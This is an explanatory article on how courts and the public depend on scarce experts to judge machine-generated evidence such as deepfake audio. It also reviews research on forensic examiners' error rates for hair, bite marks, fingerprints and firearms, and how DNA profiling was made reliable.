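# Dependence on a few specialists to judge machine-generated evidence

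## What it means to depend on specialists for evidence

Machine-generated evidence is material made by a computer system and used to settle a question. The voice on a recording may be synthetic, a program may have estimated whose DNA is on a knife, or an AI system may have written the paper behind a scientific claim. A checker, such as a judge, a laboratory, a journal referee or another program, then has to decide whether the material is genuine or correct. Machines now produce such material faster and more cheaply than most people can check it, so the decision tends to pass to an expert class, the people with the training, tools and access to check a given kind of evidence. Courts, regulators and the public rely on what these experts report.

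A 2019 custody dispute in a British court shows the problem on a small scale. A mother said her child's father was violent and produced an audio file in which he appeared to threaten her. The father, who lived in Dubai, denied saying the words, but when his lawyer, Byron James, played him the file, he agreed that it "sounded precisely like him", in James's account as quoted by Nelson (2020) in *Family Lawyers*. James later told Ryan, in *'Deepfake' audio evidence used in UK court to discredit Dubai dad*, that the father's side had obtained the original file and studied its metadata, the data a device stores about when and how it made a file. The metadata showed that someone had edited the recording after the call, and where, and the court dismissed it as fake. James is the only public source because the court sat in private. He calls the file a deepfake, which may be too strong a word, since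 he describes a real call that the mother had doctored using ordinary software and online tutorials.

A judge can settle much of such a dispute without technical help. Under the Family Justice Council's *Litigants guide to covert recordings*, a person who wants to use a secret recording in an English family court must be ready to hand over an unedited version if the court orders it. The judge can also question both parents and compare the recording with the other evidence. In the Canadian case *R. v. Medow*, a man on trial for assaulting a police officer questioned the authenticity of the footage, but the officer's body camera and the squad car camera had both recorded the whole encounter (CANTECH Law, *That's not me, that's a deepfake!*, 2026). Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that the court accepted that deepfake technology exists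 and is improving, but rejected the unsupported claim of manipulation. Both cameras belonged to the police, so the second recording would have been weak evidence against manipulation if the defendant had had real grounds for suspecting the force.

A judge cannot tell by listening whether a recorded voice is real if even the person whose voice it appears to be cannot find a fault in it. Few judges know what traces an edit leaves in a file, and when an expert explains them, the judge has no direct way to tell whether the expert is right. Such disputes seem to be rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts, and noted that few cases had come to light.

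### Three kinds of evidence and the cost of checking them

A generated recording passed off as real raises a question of authentication, which is whether the item is what the party offering it says it is. An openly offered computer analysis, such as a program's match between two faces, raises a question of reliability, since everyone agrees that a machine produced it and the dispute is over how often the method gets the right answer. Maura Grossman, a Canadian law professor, draws this line between "unacknowledged" and "acknowledged" AI evidence in Canadian Lawyer's *Professor Maura Grossman on how courts can confront AI-generated evidence* (2026). AI-written code, papers and proofs raise a question of correctness, for which it hardly matters who or what the author was. A test that answers one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, software that correctly flags a paper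 as AI-written doesn't help decide whether the paper's results hold.

All three have the same economic problem, the verification gap, which is the difference between the cost of producing a piece of evidence and the cost of checking it. The mother in the custody case produced hers with easily available software. Exposing her took the original file, people who could read it and a lawyer who thought to ask. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this gap is widening. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises with the delay before anyone learns whether it was right and with the premium that scarce experts can charge. In this model, people under pressure to automate use machine output unchecked, so the shortage of checking does not slow its use, and hidden risks build up.

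Better AI may not close the gap, even though the progress that helps a forger also helps a detector. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) gives two reasons. People can keep using less reliable systems, however reliable the best ones become. And a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, while a better verifier must still check papers one at a time. The second reason is much weaker where the check is a program that runs in seconds.

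*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a checker that could close the gap. Its verdicts must track the truth, it must use far fewer resources than producing the item, and it must withstand a producer who is trying to get false claims past it. Such checkers exist today only where claims are formal, as with proofs, running programs and the rules of games. The paper also calculates the loss from using an imperfect checker. Suppose a machine produces *N* candidate answers and a checker keeps the one it scores highest. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of ρ*s*, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected maximum of *N* draws. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, a checker with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2 per cent of the gain from a perfect checker. Producing more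 candidates raises the total gain, but this checker still loses about half of what a perfect one would achieve. The calculation favours the checker because it assumes that ρ stays constant while producers learn what the checker rewards.

### Four ways of checking

The most direct way to check evidence is to inspect it. Anyone can listen to a recording or read a paper, but few people are good at judging whether it is genuine. Trained examiners and detectors (software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a file) notice more than a layperson does, but they also make mistakes. A forger can also inspect the item and keep improving it until it passes.

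Laypeople depend less on specialists when tracing an item's history, which means asking where it came from and who has handled it since. The Transparency Project, a British charity that explains family court decisions, describes a case in which someone had digitally altered drug-test reports. The court might have relied on those reports to allow a father significant unsupervised contact with a child. The judge ordered the testing agency to send its reports straight to the court from then on, a remedy that required no forensic skill. Reading metadata does take skill, however, and some items have no history left to trace. Nelson points out that the original file is not always available.

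A checker can also repeat the work by rerunning an analysis or an experiment, though some things, such as an unrecorded conversation, cannot be repeated. Repetition is in principle the standard method of science, but scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data, and one group spent about 60 analysing a third of the data, so only another large team could repeat the work.

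The last way is to check a formal proof. Someone writes a claim and every step of the argument for it in a formal language, and a small trusted program verifies the steps. Anyone with a computer can run the program, but experts are still needed to confirm that the specification, the formal statement of what the proof is supposed to establish, means what its readers think it means. The method works for mathematics and some software, but it cannot show, for example, what a man said on the telephone.

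### Reasons for believing an expert

Someone who can do none of this must take another person's word, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that can be rational. Hardwig argues that it can. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim *p*, and a layperson, B, has none. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, for instance by learning that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. These reasons are odd because they are not evidence for *p*. Learning about A does not strengthen the case for *p*, and any chain of such appeals must end with someone who holds the evidence itself. But if B were irrational to rely on A, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since no one can master more than a small part of what is known.

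Many readers resist the conclusion Hardwig draws from this, that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts. B may put objections to A, but only A and A's fellow experts can judge whether the objections are any good. If B asks another expert, C, about A, B then depends on C. Hardwig allows an exception where the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow specialists, who can test the argument itself and will discover any bias. When experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, Hardwig says the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose a view in a way that he admits is not rational. This is awkward for judges because they have to rule.

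In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts. He thinks Hardwig is too quick to treat the layperson's trust as blind, because a novice who cannot follow either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one has better reasons than the other. He finds five possible sources of such grounds, though each can mislead.

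The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Most of the premises will be esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, but how the experts answer each other may be revealing. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. But a coached witness can give the same impression, and coaching is a thriving business in adversarial legal systems.

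Counting how many other experts agree with each side seems safer, and this is where Goldman's argument is most exact. Suppose an expert calls a recording fake in 80 per cent of the cases where it is fake and in 20 per cent of the cases where it is genuine. Her verdict multiplies the odds of fakery by four, which turns an even chance into 80 per cent. If a second expert of the same quality works independently and agrees, the odds go to sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent. The second multiplier, however, is

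P(second agrees | first says fake, and it is fake) ÷ P(second agrees | first says fake, and it is genuine).

If the second expert would have agreed with the first whether the first was right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at four to one. The same holds if the second expert agrees only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is correct for an expert who only repeats another's view, but it is unclear how often real experts do this. Goldman argues that people in one field very commonly share teachers and influences, so a novice should not assume independence by default.

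Credentials and the ratings of other experts are open to the same doubt. A certificate shows that established members of a field were satisfied with a newcomer's grasp of methods they already accepted, so if those methods are poor, the certificate is weak evidence that the newcomer's judgments are reliable.

A specialist's interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. But rival specialists often both have a stake, and a bias shared by a whole discipline is nearly impossible for an outsider to see.

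Goldman thinks the best source of evidence about an expert is probably their track record. A novice in 2001 could not have checked a prediction of a solar eclipse in 2130, but anyone standing in the right place on the day will be able to. An expert who is repeatedly right about things that anyone can later check must know something. But a juror cannot look up the witnesses' past performance, and the method works only for questions whose answers eventually become clear to everyone.

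### Services nobody can judge afterwards

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Wine is not a credence good, because a drinker learns whether it is good by drinking it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, by Emons, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake shoes. The driver can tell that the brakes work afterward, but not whether the old shoes needed replacing, because the brakes would work just as well if the old shoes had been sound.

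Sellers seem to take advantage of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's family member. They separate three abuses: doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work not done. In their model, the market keeps experts honest if customers are alike and it is costly to take a diagnosis to a second expert for treatment. It also requires either that the customer can verify what work the expert did, as when a mechanic hands back the old part, or that the expert is liable when the problem persists.

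A forensic report on a disputed recording is an extreme example of a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Liability gives the court little protection because errors seldom come to light. The remaining safeguard is verifiability, which here means that the examiner discloses the files, settings and steps so that someone else can check them. Even this protects the court only against dishonesty. The credence-good model deliberately leaves out differences in experts' skill, so an honest examiner with a bad method would pass every test in it.

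### When dependence becomes fragile

People usually rely on experts without coming to harm. They are right to cross bridges whose load calculations they could not follow and to take drugs whose chemistry they never learned. Bridges are the easier case because thousands of engineers can check a design, the river does not adapt to exploit weaknesses in inspections, and a collapse is public and ruinous for the firm that signed the drawings. Medicine is more mixed, as the Swiss operations suggest, but over many patients the difference between good and bad care shows in how many recover. Reliance becomes fragile as these safeguards are lost, which happens under four conditions.

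One problem is a shortage of people who can check a specialist's judgment. If a field has only three specialists, all trained in the same laboratory, a second opinion adds little to the first, and the person asked to review a specialist's work may be that specialist's former student. A small field is also easier to influence, and its members have more to lose by contradicting one another.

A past success rate is a less reliable guide to future accuracy when an adversary profits from errors. A detector's record against last year's forgeries may be a poor guide to how it will do against this year's, since forgers choose what to submit and can discard whatever fails. By contrast, a bridge inspector's record is a fair guide to next year because steel does not adapt to inspection.

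If no later feedback shows who was right, neither the checker nor the public can learn from mistakes. The checker's confidence then grows with experience whether or not accuracy improves, and the public never gets the track record that Goldman considered a novice's best resource for judging experts.

When one side pays a specialist to check evidence, the specialist has a stake in the result, and the payment also determines which checks are done. If the other side can afford its own expert, that expert can expose a slanted report.

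The custody case came close to meeting all four conditions. The mother stood to gain if the court believed the recording. ABA Journal's *Courts and lawyers struggle with growing prevalence of deepfakes* says the father's own experts exposed it, and if they had been mistaken, a closed hearing would have left outsiders little chance of finding out. The original file settled the matter, but the mother could easily have lost or deleted it. "We were lucky to get the original audio file," James told Ryan. Without it, the court would have had to weigh the father's denial against a recording that he admitted sounded exactly like him.

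## How often forensic examiners are wrong

Courts have relied on fingerprint examiners for more than a century and on firearms examiners for about a hundred years. For most of that time nobody measured how often either group was wrong. Researchers have since reported false-match rates ranging from about one in 600 comparisons for fingerprints, in a large FBI study, to one in six for bite marks.

### How examiners compare patterns

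An examiner compares a mark of unknown origin with a possible source and decides whether they are alike enough to share an origin. With fingerprints, the mark is a latent print, the partial and often smudged impression that a finger leaves on an object, and the possible source is a set of clean prints that police took earlier. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes the usual steps. The examiner marks the features of the latent print, such as places where a ridge splits, compares them with the clean print, and judges whether they agree closely enough. In many laboratories a colleague then verifies the result. Examiners have no common rule for how much agreement is enough. Some look for eight or twelve matching features, others use no number, and some rule out a match on a single difference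 that distortion cannot explain.

The spiral grooves in a gun's barrel leave marks on the bullet, and small flaws in the metal scratch it. The examiner first checks the class characteristics, such as calibre and the number and width of the grooves, which all guns of one model share. If these agree, the examiner compares the finer scratches under a microscope. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners lets its members declare a common origin when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". It defines agreement as sufficient when the examiner is convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely, and PCAST pointed out that this definition is circular.

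Hair examiners compare two hairs side by side under a microscope, but no national database shows how common any combination of features is. Bite-mark examiners, who are mostly dentists, compare an injury with a mould or photograph of a suspect's teeth.

PCAST calls these methods subjective because the decisive steps happen in the examiner's head and nobody can test them one at a time. It argues that the only way to measure the accuracy of such a method is to give many examiners samples whose true answer is known and count the mistakes. PCAST does not accept experience or certification as a substitute for this testing.

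### Why the errors stayed hidden

Examiners seldom find out whether a match was right. A conviction doesn't independently confirm it, because the jury may have relied on the match. Some research has the same problem. PCAST describes a 1999 paper in which 29 forensic dentists and 80 other people looked at photographs of bite marks from 50 court cases and judged whether an adult or a child had made each one. The researchers scored the answers against the court verdicts. Every group did badly, but some of the verdicts may also have been wrong.

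Many examiners work for the police. A group of firearms specialists that met to review a major test of bullet comparison included staff of the FBI, the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department and the San Francisco police. Examiners in such laboratories can easily hear the detectives' theory of a case, and their employers have little reason to reopen the evidence after a conviction.

The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, reports in *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015) that the FBI's hair examiners taught their techniques to between 500 and 1,000 analysts from state and local laboratories, so a second opinion from one of those analysts was hardly independent.

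The profession's view of error made all this harder to notice. A 1984 Justice Department manual called fingerprinting "both infallible and feasible", and examiners commonly testified that the method always gave the right answer when applied correctly. By this reasoning, any mistake was human error and the method's own error rate was zero, so no mistake could count as evidence against the method.

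DNA testing gave an independent answer to some of the same questions. By 2016, according to PCAST, it had exonerated 342 convicted people in the United States, many of whom had faced experts who overstated what similar hairs, bullets or bite marks proved. In 2002 the FBI checked some of its own hair comparisons against DNA and found that 11 per cent of the hairs its examiners had matched came from different people. That figure is the share of declared matches that were wrong, so it depends on how often the police had the right suspect as well as on the examiners' skill. If 89 per cent of the suspects had been the true source, about 11 per cent of an examiner's matches would have been wrong even if the examiner had declared them at random.

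In 2005 Congress asked for an inquiry into forensic science, after noting that hardly anyone had studied the needs of disciplines other than DNA. A National Academy of Sciences committee responded with *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). It concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearm identifications, "without any meaningful scientific validation". The committee blamed the failures on fragmented laboratories, uneven training and a lack of research, not on a few rogue analysts.

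### Hair and bite marks

In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing what hair examiners had told juries. They announced the first results in April 2015, jointly with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*, examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96 per cent) of the 268 trials in which their testimony helped the prosecution. Defendants received the death penalty in at least 35 of these cases, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of them. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) adds that 26 of the FBI's 28 examiners had given erroneous testimony or submitted erroneous reports.

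According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), the typical mistakes were saying or implying that a hair came from one person and nobody else, which microscopy cannot establish, and attaching a statistical weight to the match. The reviewers were judging examiners' claims, so the 96 per cent measures overstatement, and some of those hairs may well have come from the defendants. But with 26 of 28 examiners making the same kind of error, a defendant could hardly have found an FBI hair examiner to contradict the one testifying.

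Bite mark analysis did worse than hair analysis because the method itself seems unsound. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the data supported none of the three premises the field needs: that each person's front teeth are unique, that skin records that uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can read it.

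The few experiments support this. In a 1975 test that PCAST summarises, examiners attributed 28 per cent of photographs of fresh bite marks to the wrong source, and 84 per cent of photographs of day-old marks. In a 2010 test, researchers marked live pigs with a biting machine fitted with casts of human teeth. When the casts came from someone who was not among the options, board-certified examiners still named one of the three people listed 17 per cent of the time. Experts also disagree about whether an injury is a bite at all. Of two experts shown the same image, one was certain that teeth had made the injury and the other doubted it, both on the basis of experience. Some practitioners objected that excluding bite marks would make some offenders harder to convict. PCAST answered that the remedy is a valid method, but advised against spending much money looking for one.

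### Several examiners and the wrong man

Fingerprint comparison has a much better scientific basis, but its best-known error was made by well-trained people in a leading laboratory. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, investigators found a print on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner concluded with "100 percent certainty" that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and colleagues at the FBI agreed. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. The FBI withdrew it after examining the prints of another man, Daoud, and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later recounted the case.

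The two prints were similar, but the examiners overlooked "important differences" between them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006). PCAST explains that the first examiner marked seven points on the latent print before seeing Mayfield's, then reinterpreted five of them to fit it. Once the examiners had about ten points of similarity, Mayfield's print led them to expect more, and they began to find features that were not in the latent print.

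Verification was weak protection against this kind of mistake. In many laboratories, the verifier knew what the first examiner had concluded. By Goldman's arithmetic, a colleague who only follows the first examiner adds nothing to the odds that the conclusion is right. The FBI later required its examiners to document a latent print before looking at any known print. It also introduced blind verification, in which the verifier does not know the first result, for its riskiest cases, such as those that rest on a single print.

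### What examiners know about the case

In 2006 the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case five years earlier. The researchers led the examiners to believe that these were the wrongly matched prints from the Mayfield case and told them to ignore that information. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

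This is strong evidence that context can change an expert's reading of the same marks, but it doesn't establish how often that happens, since only five people took part and the suggestion pushed them away from a match, whereas a detective who is sure of a suspect pushes towards one. In a small 2009 study, Langenburg and colleagues gave some examiners information meant to bias them by heightening their attention and gave a control group a neutral description. The groups with the biasing information made no false matches in 69 conclusive comparisons, while the control group made one false match in 43. Warnings may make examiners more cautious, which is also a bias but one that protects suspects.

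FBI scientists found a related problem when they recorded how examiners marked up prints. In more than 90 per cent of identifications, the examiner changed the features marked on the latent print after seeing a known print that appeared to match, more often adding features than removing them. Some changes are legitimate, since a clear print can help an examiner make sense of a smudge. But the match then rests partly on features the examiner marked only after seeing the suspect's print. Laboratories can reduce the risk by withholding confessions and witness statements from examiners, and by making them mark the latent print before they see the known one. The FBI now requires examiners to mark the latent print first, and PCAST wanted every laboratory to do the same.

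### How a black-box study works

The National Academy's criticism led to a series of black-box studies, including the FBI's test of firearms examiners, described in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). The researchers collected bullets and cartridge cases from more than 28,000 test shots, using three makes of pistol and steel ammunition that takes marks poorly, to make the comparisons hard. They sorted these into sets of one questioned item and two from a known gun. In about a third of the sets, the known gun had also fired the questioned item. In the rest, another gun of the same model had fired it. Each volunteer received 30 sets and judged each one as identification, elimination, inconclusive or unsuitable. The staff who dealt with volunteers had no information about the specimens, and the analysts never learned who the volunteers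 were.

Tests need to include sets without a match. In many earlier tests, according to *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), every cartridge case had a partner, so examiners only had to pick the closest one. That strategy would be dangerous in a real investigation, where the examiner may not have the gun that was used.

The researchers then compute two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between items from different sources that examiners wrongly call a match, and the false negative rate is the share of comparisons between items from the same source that they wrongly rule out. A false positive can lead to an innocent person's conviction, while a false negative can lead to a guilty person being cleared or, if the evidence points to somebody else, deprive an innocent suspect of their best defence.

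### Fingerprint results

In the FBI's 2011 study of fingerprints, 169 examiners each judged 100 pairs of prints. To make the non-matching pairs realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of different fingers, a rate of 0.17 per cent. They made the opposite error far more often, wrongly ruling out 7.5 per cent of true matches.

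In a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2 per cent, a much higher rate than in the FBI study. The task should have been easier, because the researchers had not picked lookalikes. They thought that 35 of the 42 might be clerical errors but could not be sure. Without those 35, the rate falls to 0.7 per cent, but PCAST still counted them because a clerical error in a real case can also send someone to prison. The gap between the two studies is much wider than either study's margin of error. The upper limits are one in 306 for the FBI and one in 18 for Miami-Dade, and PCAST recommended giving jurors both.

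*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) is the latest large study. In it, 156 examiners compared latent prints with candidates from the FBI's current database, which is larger than the one used in 2011 and so can produce closer lookalikes. To and Cuellar (2026), in their guide to the data, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to pairs from different people and 2,830 to pairs from the same finger. Examiners made false matches in 0.2 per cent of the different-source responses, or about 0.3 per cent if inconclusive and "no value" answers are left out. They made false exclusions in 4.2 per cent of the same-source responses. The false match rate had not risen with the bigger database.

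One participant made most of the false matches. False matches were 0.2 per cent of 11,394 responses, or about two dozen, so this person must have wrongly matched at least one in ten of the different-source pairs they saw. The other examiners together had a rate of around one in a thousand. The average is therefore too low for that participant and too high for the others, and a defendant needs to know which kind of examiner is testifying.

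Accuracy also depends on the quality of the print. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, graded 373 latent prints by quality. Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 67.7 per cent of the "good" prints and the wrong one for 4.5 per cent. For the "ugly" prints, they were right for 31 per cent and wrong for 16.7 per cent. Most of the remaining results were inconclusive. Many of the errors were failures to find a match that was in the database.

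### Two sums for reading an error rate

A study with no errors does not show that a method has none. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the comparisons are independent. The chance of getting through *n* comparisons without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

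In a 2011 Australian study, fingerprint experts compared 444 pairs of clearly different prints and made no errors. The 95 per cent upper bound on their error rate is 3/444, or one in 148, the figure PCAST gives. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. To support that claim at the same confidence level, examiners would have to make 33 million comparisons without an error.

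The rule is too generous when a few people make most of the errors. The Australian study tested 37 experts. If a careless examiner would be sure to make at least one error in such a test, the relevant *n* is 37 people, and up to 3/37, or about 8 per cent, of the profession could be careless without any such examiner appearing in the study.

The other sum concerns searches. An error rate applies to one comparison, but a computer that searches a database hands the examiner a list of the closest candidates. Suppose the chance of a false match is 1 in 300 for each similar-looking candidate, the list has ten names, and the true source is not on it. The chance of at least one false match is

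1 − (299/300)¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 per cent,

or about one search in 30. To see what this does to the matches an examiner reports, suppose the true source is on the list half the time and the examiner identifies it 63 per cent of the time, as in the 2025 study. Out of 1,000 searches, about 313 would end in a correct match and 16 in a false one, so about one reported match in 20 would be wrong. Real figures will differ, because lookalikes vary in difficulty and an independent second examiner would catch many of the errors. But an examiner can be right in 299 comparisons out of 300 and still produce false matches fairly often.

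### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Firearms examiners in the FBI study had a false positive rate of 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases. Monson and colleagues estimated these rates with a model that allows each examiner a different error rate. The corresponding false negative rates were 2.87 and 1.87 per cent. About 80 per cent of the 173 examiners made no errors on bullets, while the worst wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching sets.

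These rates depend on what happens to the inconclusive answers, and there were a great many. For bullets from different guns, examiners gave 20 identifications, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusives. For bullets from the same gun, they gave 1,076 identifications, 41 eliminations and 288 inconclusives. The same answers yield three different pairs of error rates:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors, different guns | Errors, same gun |
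|---|---|---|
| Included, but not as errors | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 329 of 1,405 (23%) |

Monson and colleagues use the first method. They argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be false because it is not a claim about the source, and that some bullets carry too few marks for an examiner to decide. An examiner who says so is being honest and avoids a false identification, the error courts fear most.

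The statistician Maria Cuellar compares counting "inconclusive" answers as correct to giving a student full marks for writing "inconclusive" in an exam. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) reviews the firearms studies and concludes that all of them have flaws serious enough to make them invalid, and that error rates remain unknown. Cuellar told the science magazine Undark that this does not mean the rates are high, saying "We don't know how bad this is" (*Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026). The statistician Alicia Carriquiry agrees that the error rates are unknown, but says that the marks are informative and that high-resolution microscopy with suitable statistics gives good results.

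Counting every inconclusive result as an error goes too far, because it treats a refusal to guess as no better than a false accusation. But examiners were inconclusive about 65 per cent of the time when the guns were different and 20 per cent when they were the same. Under the conditions of this study, an inconclusive result is about three times as likely if the suspect's gun did not fire the bullet, so a defendant could fairly use it as evidence. PCAST prefers to leave inconclusives out of the error rates reported to jurors, since a jury usually hears about an examination because it ended in a match.

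The choice matters more because examiners seem to call fewer comparisons inconclusive at work than in studies. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, and colleagues found in a 2022 survey that firearms examiners called about 20 per cent of their cases inconclusive, compared with more than 50 per cent in some studies. Real cases may be easier, because Monson and colleagues designed their comparisons to be hard. But if examiners at work would give a verdict on half of the 1,861 comparisons called inconclusive in that study, and were wrong in the same 2 per cent of verdicts, the false positive rate would double to about 1.4 per cent. The inconclusive comparisons were presumably the hardest, so the rate could rise further.

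### Volunteers who know they are being tested

Nearly all the examiners in black-box studies volunteered and knew that researchers would score their answers. Of the 256 who showed interest in the FBI firearms study, 173 took part. The weakest examiners may not have volunteered, and those who did may have taken more care than usual. Monson and colleagues reply that research rules required informed consent, and that slipping fake items into casework on a national scale would risk mixing them with real evidence. They also told volunteers to skip their laboratories' usual quality checks, which could make the study's error rates higher than those in practice.

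The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that one laboratory can run blind tests. Its managers have disguised mock cases as ordinary ones since 2015. By June 2021, examiners had made 570 determinations in 51 blind firearms cases. None was unsatisfactory, though examiners reported an inconclusive result in about 40 per cent of comparisons that had a definite answer. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about one in 190 on the rate of unsatisfactory results. The bound on false matches is higher, because only some of the determinations were comparisons of different guns.

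Some examiners recognised the disguised tests, in one instance because a gun smelled too old. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (Scurich, Albright and colleagues, 2025) compares the same laboratory's results when examiners recognised a test and when they did not. According to Undark, examiners who recognised a test were 43.5 per cent more likely to answer "inconclusive". In a letter to the journal that published the paper, Dror wrote that the data refuted "the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as researchers have run them so far.

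The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Only 3 of 11 examiners spotted the mock samples, and they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Peter Stout, the laboratory's head and a co-author, warns that the results may not generalise to the country's firearms examiners, who he estimates number about 900. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist who chairs the firearms subcommittee of the American standards body, says that comparing national studies with tests inside one laboratory is "comparing apples to oranges". By March 2026 the journal had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. The finding still makes it harder to assume that rates in open tests match those in casework. Some courts now keep firearms examiners' testimony from jurors, while others admit it.

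### How examiners' bodies have replied

Officials have often replied that a second examiner verifies the first one's work. The Justice Department told PCAST that the chance of two examiners making the same error is the product of their error rates. By that reasoning, two examiners who are each wrong once in 300 comparisons would both be wrong once in 90,000. PCAST rejected this calculation because hard prints are hard for everyone, so examiners' errors may be correlated, and it called for experiments instead.

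Experiments suggest that blind verification would catch most false matches. In the 2025 fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false match, although 15 per cent of the false exclusions recurred. In Miami-Dade, second examiners reviewed 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none. Independent checking helps, as the Justice Department said, but only when the verifier does not know the first examiner's conclusion.

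Firearms examiners accepted much of this in the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025). The group included the president of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, FBI staff and Weller. It reviewed a study by NIST and the research company Noblis in which 49 examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons. Two of the 49 made more than half of the false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. Yet only 12 per cent of participants said their agencies always required blind verification, and 61 per cent said their agencies verified only some decisions. The group unanimously recommended verifying every decision.

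The group also warned against quoting an overall error rate from the study, since results varied with the gun, the ammunition, the damage to the bullet and the examiner. For example, nearly all the false exclusions came from comparisons of two different kinds of ammunition. The warning is reasonable, but it leaves a court without an error rate for the case in front of it. The group stood by the profession's position that when two experts disagree over whether the marks are sufficient for a decision, neither is simply wrong. It also noted that most participants who made no errors gave more inconclusive answers than average, so a laboratory that rewards a clean record may get examiners who avoid deciding.

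### How DNA profiling was repaired

DNA profiling had the same problem at first. When prosecutors first brought DNA evidence to court in the late 1980s, people called it infallible. But PCAST reports that laboratories had no validated, consistent way to define a DNA pattern, to decide whether two patterns matched within a given tolerance, or to work out how often a match would occur by chance. In 1989 a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence for these reasons. Over the following years, scientists from inside and outside forensic laboratories developed reliable procedures together.

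The repaired method of DNA analysis depends much less on trust in the analyst. For a sample from one person, or a simple mixture from two, the protocols define each step precisely enough for researchers to test it separately. Genetic databases show how common each feature is in the population, so anyone can recalculate the probability of a chance match. Nothing comparable exists yet for the ridges of a smudged fingerprint, although PCAST thought that image-analysis software could make fingerprint comparison objective as well. Complex mixtures from several people remain difficult, and laboratories increasingly interpret them with software.

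Two things that helped repair DNA evidence may be hard to copy in other fields. Academic geneticists already understood DNA, so many experts did not depend on police laboratories for their training or jobs. DNA profiles also record inherited units that can be counted, whereas the scratches on a bullet vary with the ammunition and the wear on the gun. Bite mark analysis lacks both a large group of independent experts and countable units.

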